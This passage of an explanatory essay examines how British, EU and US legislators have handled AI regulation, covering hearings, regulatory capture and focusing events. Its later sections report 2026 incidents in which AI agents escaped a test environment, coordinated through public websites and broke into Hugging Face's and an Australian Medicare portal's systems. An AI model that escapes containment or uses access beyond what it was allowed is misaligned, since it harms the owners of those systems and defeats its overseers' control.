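British legislators started earlier than either. A House of Lords committee took evidence from 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions for a report published in April 2018. The report concluded that general AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage, and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields.

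The government took the same position in a white paper in March 2023, setting out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asking existing regulators to apply them without a new law. The consultation drew 409 written responses. In August 2023 a House of Commons committee urged ministers to bring in a narrowly focused AI bill that November, warning that the EU and the United States might otherwise set the standards. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in October that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and the government kept its approach when it replied to the consultation in February 2024.

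Sunak's government built the capacity to test models instead of legislating. It hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which several developers allow to examine models before release. This resembles the preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend, and it gives the government information that senators had to ask OpenAI for by letter. But developers grant this access voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop a release.

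The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it did not produce the bill. In December 2024 it opened a consultation on copyright and AI, which received more than 11,500 responses. The government's preferred option would have let developers train on published work unless the owner had opted out. About 3% of respondents to the online survey supported it. Copyright owners had strong reasons to reply, so this isn't a measure of public opinion. But ministers learned from it how much opposition they faced, which they would not have learned from a closed forum with a balanced guest list.

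In September 2026 a parliamentary committee again called for a dedicated AI bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on 30 November he proposed that Britain use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham reasonably argues that one country's rules have limited force over companies based mostly in another, but the EU has the same problem and deals with it by applying its rules to any developer that sells there.

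### Comparing the three

| | US Senate forums | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Closed discussion; published statements | Public consultation and drafts; many private meetings | Public inquiries and consultations; private model testing |
| Balance | 45% of places to companies and their associations | 29% of replies from business, but 84 of 97 senior Commission meetings in 2023 | Open to anyone; replies reflect who has most at stake |
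| Time | 11 months from announcement to roadmap | About four and a half years from white paper to law in force | More than eight years since the Lords report |
| Binding result | None from the forums themselves | AI Act, with duties on model developers since August 2025 | No dedicated statute |

Of the three processes, only the EU's produced a law. The EU had promised to legislate before it consulted, and it had an institution whose job was to draft the bill. Schumer's forums had no bill to discuss, and the committees that received the roadmap could ignore it. Openness does not explain the difference, since Britain's process was the most open to ordinary replies but has produced no AI statute, and the EU's combined public consultation with a great deal of private lobbying.

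In Britain, a government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass a bill if it wants to, but successive governments chose not to introduce an AI bill. More engagement would not have changed that, because by 2026 ministers had already heard the case for a bill from two parliamentary committees.

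## How witnesses and developers shape the agenda

Even when legislators consult hundreds of people, they consider only a few of the rules they could make. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process of deciding, long before a vote, which harms deserve attention and which remedies are worth discussing. Agenda-setting is especially easy in early hearings, because most members have not yet decided what the problem is.

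Witnesses and developers shape the agenda of a congressional hearing in roughly four steps, starting with the chair's choice of witnesses. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called a hearing for 8 May 2025 on how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up AI innovation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). He invited four company executives to represent different parts of the AI supply chain, none of whom had much reason to explain why the regulations existed.

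The chair then usually defines the problem, in an opening statement that comes before any testimony. Blumenthal told his May 2023 hearing that Congress had failed on social media and must not fail again on AI, which suggests a need for rules to protect the public. Cruz described AI as a race against China that the United States had to win, and on that view most rules look like obstacles.

Next, someone proposes a concrete remedy, as Altman did in May 2023 when he suggested licences for the most capable models. The first specific proposal has an advantage because people can start discussing its details at once. Senator Ossoff soon asked Altman where the threshold should be, a question about how to license AI rather than whether to.

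Finally, someone dismisses other remedies as unrealistic, which is easier than showing that they are bad. At a July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. As Leach (2026) notes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, two of the three witnesses that day, Bengio and Russell, had signed the open letter calling for a pause. Blumenthal's forecast was correct, but he was one of the people who could have helped bring a pause about.

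Senators did most of the agenda-setting in these examples, and a developer supplied only the remedy. Leach gives the companies a larger part.

### Six hearings and three shared ideas

Leach studied the six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which produced about 15 hours of testimony. The three in 2024 dealt with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then marked passages of testimony, usually about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. The study draws on Winner's argument about early choices and on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that powerful people can shape what others believe is in their own interest.

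Leach finds three ideas that company witnesses often expressed and senators shared. One is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said in May 2023 that AI might one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not. In July Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Russell, an academic, made the largest claim, valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

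Another shared idea is that nobody can stop AI. Nvidia's William Dally said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Leach argues that senators who believe this will not seriously consider slowing the technology down.

The third idea is national rivalry, which Leach calls "AI nationalism". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI that strengthened open societies. Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, warned the 2024 deepfakes hearing against copying China's "state-driven" regulation, which he contrasted with America's market-driven tradition. But he also said "something needs to be done", so an appeal to American values does not always mean opposition to rules.

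Leach presents these ideas as the industry's, which senators then took up, but senators sometimes voiced them first at the hearings. Booker mentioned the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May hearing shows that Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer, and Durbin of finding new medicines, in their opening statements, before Altman testified. Durbin said he had "heard of" AI's potential, so the companies may well have reached him earlier by some other route, but hearing transcripts can't show whether they did.

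### Counting the industry's witnesses

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". He reports in one place that 21 people testified, and in another that ten of sixteen participants came from industry. His appendix lists 21 people. It classes eight of them only as technology industry, gives three more, including Marcus and Bengio, a second label such as academia, and labels another two "formerly" technology industry. The industry's share is therefore 38% counting only the first eight, 52% including those with a second label, and 62% also including the former industry members. None of these shares is overwhelming, and only two of the 21, Altman and Amodei, ran frontier developers.

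The witness list was still unusual, by margins too wide to depend on one or two invitations. At least nine of the 21 witnesses (43%) represented companies, counting the magazine publisher Condé Nast, whereas corporations average about 8% of witnesses at legislative hearings in the House and only slightly more when there is no bill. About a third were academics, also far above the norm. The only serving official was New Hampshire's secretary of state, and there were no federal officials, who are normally the largest group at such hearings.

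A list like this makes it plausible that companies influenced the senators, but the study does not measure how much. It is one scholar's reading, with no count of how often each idea came up and no comparison group, such as hearings where most witnesses were academics. If senators talk about China and cures for cancer just as much at those hearings, the company witnesses are not the reason.

Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI's development. That is hard to reconcile with their support for licences, since a developer without a licence would have had to stop. Senators also came to favour an oversight body that IBM had argued against. They were not simply repeating what the industry told them, although OpenAI and Microsoft did support such a body.

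Part of the disagreement is about AI itself. Leach quotes with approval the linguist Emily Bender's view that companies are promising "everything machines" they cannot deliver. Readers who expect AI to keep improving quickly will see some of the same passages as reasonable forecasts. The study is most convincing about what the hearings neglected. Senators heard a lot about future benefits and dangers, and much less about matters such as AI's energy use or who would receive the profits.

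### From influence to capture

Influence of this kind is not necessarily regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence. A good law that a company persuaded Congress to pass would therefore not be capture, nor would a bad law that Congress wrote without the industry's influence.

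Researchers interviewed experts on AI policy in 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for the industry to exert influence. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information, such as keeping training data secret, in 9.

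The interviewees described ways companies set the agenda that are hard to see in a transcript. Companies publish their own safety policies, which become the obvious starting point for a law. They also hold workshops for officials about which risks matter. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared debating a company to disputing the military's statistics with the military. A senator may lose such an argument even when the company is wrong.

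Most of the interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas public debate about capture usually concerns large companies that want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three interviewees discussed using regulation to limit competition, and one of them thought the idea made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

Most interviewees did not think that capture had already happened in the United States. The interviews show what informed people worried about in early 2024, but they do not measure influence. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of possible mechanisms that included agenda-setting, which probably raised the number who mentioned it. The interviewees also proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation. Without agreement on what the public interest is, people can disagree about whether the same law reflects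 capture.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion in a later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, which searched news coverage of large AI events for signs that companies were steering policy. They identified 27 patterns of capture and compared the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The two studies differ partly because Birhane and colleagues catalogued methods of influence, while Wei and colleagues also require a harmful result. Congress's failure to pass a law could meet that stricter test only if the companies caused the failure and the law would have done good.

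### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry employed 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI's federal disclosures show that its lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Those sums are small for a company of its size, and they leave out much of what the interviewees described, such as workshops and research grants.

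Election money is now much larger. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder who had testified in 2016, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and favours light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

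These donations show how much the donors care, but not whether they get the results they want. Some of the money also supports opposing goals, so the total would overstate the industry's influence in any one direction. However, the larger fund favours lighter rules, and a threat to spend money can change a politician's vote even if the money is never spent.

### The case for listening to developers

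Legislators can't avoid the problem by ignoring the companies, because often nobody else has the facts, as senators found after the Hugging Face breach. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. The former congressional staffer they interviewed recalled a hearing where former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited their employer.

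*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also describes how policymakers, aware of how little they understand, turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. The paper warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture instead. This is a reason for legislatures to learn about the technology before they need to act quickly.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups. AI threatens the business of lawyers, universities, health-care providers and media companies, and they might all ask for protection. In one example from Leach's appendix, three of the four witnesses at the 2024 journalism hearing represented media companies or their trade associations.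 This weakens the case for treating technology companies as a unique danger, but it doesn't make those companies' testimony more impartial.

Developers also disagree with each other, so a committee can use one to check another. In September 2026 OpenAI supported talks on AI legislation in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic was sceptical. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups saw a risk that the talks would let the industry police itself. But leaders of both companies supported letting independent watchdogs assess how developers build their models, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

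Disagreement between companies helps a committee only on questions where their interests differ. For example, a committee will learn little about whether companies should need permission to release a model if it asks only companies that would prefer not to need it.

### "Winning the AI Race"

Cruz's May 2025 hearing came close to that situation. The witnesses were Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres. Altman had not testified in Congress for two years. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

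According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz opened the hearing by presenting a choice between America's "entrepreneurial freedom" and Europe's "command and control policies". His model was the 1990s, when Congress regulated the internet lightly and the economy boomed. He praised the Telecommunications Act of 1996, among other laws. That act contained Section 230, the protection for online platforms that Durbin had regretted and used as a warning at a hearing in May 2023.

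IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* observed that the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, did not directly challenge this account. She spoke about research funding and technical standards, and said she was "all for winning". The parties disagreed about how to win the race, but neither leader questioned whether AI should be seen as a race. Senator Brian Schatz later came closer to questioning this when he said that senators needed to understand what they were racing for.

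The questions changed as well. In 2023 Senator Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make. In 2025 Senator Tim Sheehy asked witnesses to say, in five words or fewer, what they needed from the government to win the race. Smith wanted "more electricians" and Su wanted policies to help companies "run faster". These are sensible answers, but a witness who proposed a safety test would have appeared to miss the point of Sheehy's question.

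Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Su and Smith agreed, and Smith added that approval requirements in the states would slow innovation too. Intrator said only that a patchwork of regulations would cause friction. Cruz later said that all four had agreed it would be disastrous to adopt a heavy-handed approach, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. His summary was fair to the other three witnesses but overstated Intrator's answer.

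Cruz's question had a misleading premise, because the EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get official permission before release. Altman's 2023 licensing plan was stricter in this respect than the European law Cruz was attacking. Cruz also said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", when the legislature had passed it and the governor had vetoed it. None of the witnesses corrected him on either point when they answered.

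Schatz said he did not think anyone on the Democratic side was proposing European-style approval either. Two years earlier, a bipartisan framework had included licences, but now no one on this committee was willing to defend prior approval. Schatz then asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but that it could easily go too far. He no longer supported prior approval, or at least not the kind Cruz described, but he still supported some regulation.

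Cruz's framing lasted well beyond the hearing. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing "the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

### Why Altman's answer changed

Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted Altman's answer with his earlier support for licensing and noted that another party was now in power. Smith had also supported licensing in 2023 and had since moved away from it.

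The new Republican majority explains much about the hearing, because it made Cruz the chair and he chose the witnesses and the subject, but it explains less about the witnesses' answers. Graham and Hawley, both Republicans, had supported licences in 2023, so support for them was not limited to one party. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* reported that in September 2026, with Republicans still in control, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for more government oversight although President Trump opposed it. They would not have done so if they only wanted to please the people in power.

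New evidence could also have changed Altman's mind. He told Schatz that he had grown more afraid of excessive regulation as he "learned more about how the world works", but he did not say what he had learned. The evidence about competition had changed. DeepSeek had released R1 four months earlier, and Altman told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". A slow approval process does a country more harm when its rivals are close behind.

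By Altman's own earlier reasoning, licences had become more urgent by 2025. In 2023 he had said they were meant for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence. In his written statement in 2025, he said OpenAI was confident of reaching that milestone during Trump's time in office.

Commercial interest fits Altman's 2025 opposition well, but it would fit almost any position, including his support for licences in 2023. By 2025, ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres and other infrastructure. A delay in approving a model would have cost the company far more than in 2023. OpenAI had also asked the European Commission for lighter treatment in 2022, which suggests that its preference for fewer rules was not new. But critics said in 2023 that licences would protect OpenAI from smaller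 competitors, which would have given it a commercial reason to support them.

In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed political mood. This combination is the most likely explanation, since OpenAI had more to lose from delay and the new majority made it easier to say so in public. We can't tell from the hearing which mattered more, because both had changed by the time Altman testified. Better evidence would be a record of what OpenAI told American officials in private before the 2024 election, like the paper it sent to the European Commission.

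## How incidents and warnings prompted legislators to act in 2026

Chairs and witnesses control only part of the agenda, because a disaster can push an issue ahead of everything else legislators had planned to discuss. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and concluded that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field.

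An event can prompt legislators to act if it is rare, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. It must also cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) calls these "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell how much one mattered until later. Birkland looked for effects over the two years after an event, a period that has barely begun for the incidents of 2026.

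Harm attracts more attention when it happens all at once. A plane crash makes more news than scattered car accidents that kill more people in total. People who dismissed one event as a fluke may see a trend when a second soon follows.

An event can draw attention to a problem, but attention alone does not produce a law. According to the political scientist John Kingdon, policy changes when a recognised problem meets a workable proposal at a time when politicians are willing to act. The proposal usually has to exist already, because attention fades quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act more than a year before a national commission began investigating them. Birkland notes that conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

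Organised groups also compete over what an event means. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and mentioned the spill by name. Oil companies testified less often and talked about spills in general. Opponents of a new law can also delay it until the alarm has faded and people have started to think about the cost.

Birkland used to think that an event made the causes of a problem clearer, but he no longer does. After school shootings, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for schools. Congress responded with harsher penalties and funds for school security, largely because it could legislate on those. He now says there is no guarantee that an event will change anything.

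### What earlier "warning shots" achieved

Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a much larger danger without being a catastrophe on that scale. Past warning shots have had uneven results. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months, helped by an international agency that already had the staff to draft them. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan. COVID-19 killed millions, yet governments took until 2025 to agree on a pandemic treaty, which the United States did not join.

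The size of an event does not reliably predict the public reaction. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI warning shots* examines the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths. Afterward, support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60% to 45%, and opposition rose from about 30% to 45%. Earlier American accidents had killed people but attracted much less attention. The essay attributes much of the reaction to *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown that had opened less than two weeks before the accident.

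The government reorganised the nuclear regulator after the accident, but inspectors still often lacked the technical knowledge to see what plants needed to change. According to the essay, the industry's own safety programme worked better. A single case can show that a frightened public may get an ineffective law, but not how often that happens.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. Among other things, the event must be sudden and vivid, people must blame AI for it, and someone must have a policy ready. Two cyberattacks show why vividness matters. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline and drivers queued for petrol, although the attackers had done no physical damage. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000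 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack was more sophisticated, but it made little lasting impression outside the security community.

The essay concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. But it advocates an immediate halt to frontier AI development, and many useful laws would fail by that standard. The historical cases have the opposite bias, because writers choose famous ones, which probably make accidents seem more likely to get any political response than they are.

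Another objection is that people interpret an event through what they already believe. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames faulty software, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people have made up their minds or lost interest. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, concludes that advocates have to explain the danger before such an event. That advice suits a campaigner's interests, but it also fits Birkland's evidence on school shootings.

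The essay *Warning shots* is more optimistic. It argues that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill them too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one. On this view, a fairly harmless incident such as the Hugging Face breach could be enough to prompt action if it makes people pay attention. The events of 2026 are an early test of this idea because they include both an incident that caused limited harm and warnings that involved no new harm.

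### From the breach to the first inquiry

In the breach that OpenAI disclosed in July, hundreds of AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. No deaths or injuries were reported. The breach met one of the hardest conditions for a warning shot, because OpenAI itself said its models were responsible.

Private engagement began within days, when Altman was due to meet Senator Warner. House members then gave OpenAI an August deadline to hand over its logs. Senator Hawley opened a formal inquiry on 9 September, six to ten weeks after the disclosure. His letter asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and accused OpenAI of redacting "many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He especially criticised the company for continuing its tests after noticing the agents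 misbehaving.

Blumenthal asked about reports that the agents had used public websites to communicate and coordinate with each other. Reuters had found that the agents used a German-language wiki and more than ten other sites. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. The company replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP.

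Hawley's inquiry responded to more than the breach. Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed break-ins by their own agents, which made OpenAI's harder to dismiss as a fluke. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reported that his letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who had publicly said that week that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%.

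### A resignation and a call to slow down

The best-known warning that week came from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. He added that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

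Coxon gave an insider's account of what his colleagues believed, which legislators could not easily get from a company's official witness. He did not report a new accident. Hawley sent his letter the next day, and Van Hollen's request followed within two days of the announcement. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and to pause other advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

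Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, his partner in the House, cited the Hugging Face breach when they presented their bill, so it would be wrong to conclude that a warning works faster than an actual incident. Birkland's point about events that come close together applies here. Coxon's resignation might have been a story about one unhappy employee if the breach had not happened, and the breach might have remained a matter for cybersecurity specialists without Coxon and the other researchers.

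By Monday 14 September the leaders of several large AI companies had called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI on Tuesday, and Sanders had arranged for experts to brief senators on Wednesday. Warner, a former technology executive, told AP that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment", and many people evidently thought this was one.

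### The Senate talks on a duty of care

Senators had started negotiating a bill before the developers called for a slowdown, though those calls may have given the talks more urgency. On 11 September Reuters reported details of the talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Senator Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking those precautions, and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the government wanted to block a dangerous model's release, federal courts would have a role, and the developer could challenge the decision there. The bill would also stop states from enforcing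 their own laws on some of the same risks.

This approach has an advantage over a fixed list of tests because reasonable precautions can change with the technology. But Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Until an agency or a court decided, developers would not know whether they were complying, and a cautious company might do much more than a reckless one while both claimed to obey the law.

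In September 2026 legislators had a recognised problem and several proposals, but President Trump opposed the effort. He dismissed attempts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and said the government already had adequate powers, which suggested that he would not sign a bill. AP recalled that Washington had acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the pandemic. In both cases a Republican president had worked with Democrats in Congress because he wanted to act.

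### Three outcomes on 29 September

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. He said this frustrated him.

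That day Warner also asked the Senate to pass a separate bill by unanimous consent, a quicker procedure that one objection can defeat. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

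Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and he again described AI as a race with China, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His complaint about haste was reasonable, since the bill did not yet have a number and few senators could have studied it, but the talks he preferred had just stalled.

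While the Senate declined to act, Trump had lunch with technology executives, including Amodei, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Later that day the White House released the voluntary accord, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and lists steps to take. It also says that turning those steps into law "may make sense" over time. Trump replied "Because they're outstanding people" when reporters asked him why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

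| | Duty-of-care draft | Warner's bill | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand on developers | Take reasonable precautions and prove it on request | Give access 45 days before release, have a safety plan and report incidents | Have safety reviewed internally and externally |
| Who checks | Commerce Department, with government auditors | A new board in the Commerce Department | The companies and outside auditors |
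| Legal force | Binding if passed | Binding if passed | None |
| Position on 29 September | Talks stalled | Blocked by Cruz | Signed |

The accord was the only one of the three that needed no vote. It came roughly two weeks after the developers called for a slower pace. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised it and promised that Congress would "further deliberate", but did not commit to a bill. Senator Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

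By the end of September, senators had also suggested a certification system, strict liability for developers and, in Sanders's case, an outright ban. Birkland would expect this, because an event produces many more ideas than a legislature can adopt. This can make a law harder to pass, because senators who agree that "something" is necessary may support different bills.

### The hearing that Altman did not attend

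Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, two to three months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Hawley could not subpoena him on his own authority. In May 2023, with no comparable incident to explain, Altman had answered senators' questions in person. Legislators who rely on voluntary testimony may therefore have less access to a company after an accident, when they need it most and the company has more to lose by talking.

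OpenAI had reason to be careful, because anything Altman told the Senate could have become evidence in a lawsuit filed the day before. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued the company in California, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer-access law. The group sought a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

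Hawley focused on liability, arguing that AI developers should face the same product-liability rules as other manufacturers. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing laws might already offer some ways to hold developers responsible. Senator Graham had asked Altman about this in 2023 without getting an answer, and the California case may now settle part of it.

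METR's Chris Painter asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Several senators supported him. Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord, which the administration had described as "morally binding", because companies could decide to stop following it.

Krishnan reported that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley planned to introduce a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He had also called for mandatory national-security tests before release. Hawley had already wanted a federal right to sue in May 2023, and the breach gave him an example and a much better moment to argue for liability.

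### A city council and a foreign government

The New York City Council questioned developers on 5 October, less than a week after the Senate hearing and four weeks after Coxon's announcement. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered under oath. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to promise not to release a model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper.

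This request was more precise than most in the Senate, and the answers show why precision helps. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said the company would not release models that "we" do not consider safe, which leaves the decision with OpenAI. She added that it had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. Anthropic's Logan Graham called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process.

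The witnesses were less willing to put numbers on the danger. Graham said that Anthropic publishes its estimates of how likely some threats are. Google's Alice Friend said there was not yet a rigorous enough scientific basis for precise probabilities of some catastrophes. Meta's Shane Cahill said he did not want to be imprecise. Friend's caution is fair, but it implies that a law allowing a release only when the risk is below a certain percentage would be hard to apply.

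Six days after the White House released its voluntary accord, Dwyer also accepted that voluntary commitments were not enough and said OpenAI supported specific regulation of frontier models. The city has far less power over frontier developers than Congress does, so the hearing mainly produced sworn statements that other legislators can use.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher action on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

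Legislators can't respond to an incident while it is secret. Developers often know about a misbehaving model before anyone else, so they can influence when the political reaction starts. The reporting deadlines in Warner's bill would have reduced that influence, although a report to an American board would not necessarily have reached Canberra.

### The election and the next Congress

Schatz had said that the Senate should return before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise take up the subject afterwards. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. They will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. Many candidates had campaigned on data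 centres and surveillance, so these voters did not necessarily all want safety rules for frontier models.

The new majority will control the committees, so it will choose their subjects and witnesses and decide on many subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas they planned to print. Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, which follows directly from the summer's events. They also plan to examine the government's use of AI for surveillance and its decisions on chip exports.

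Democrats have not agreed on which committee should lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House but lost the contest for party leader to Schumer on 1 December. Schumer, who ran the closed forums of 2023, had not said what he wanted.

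Some House members are preparing for the next incident through a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is led by two Democrats and a Republican and had more than two dozen members by the end of November. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. This could shorten a delay like the one after the Hugging Face breach, although the caucus, as an informal group, has no subpoena power.

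The main proposals in early December were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also wanted certain companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. AP reported that members still disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws.

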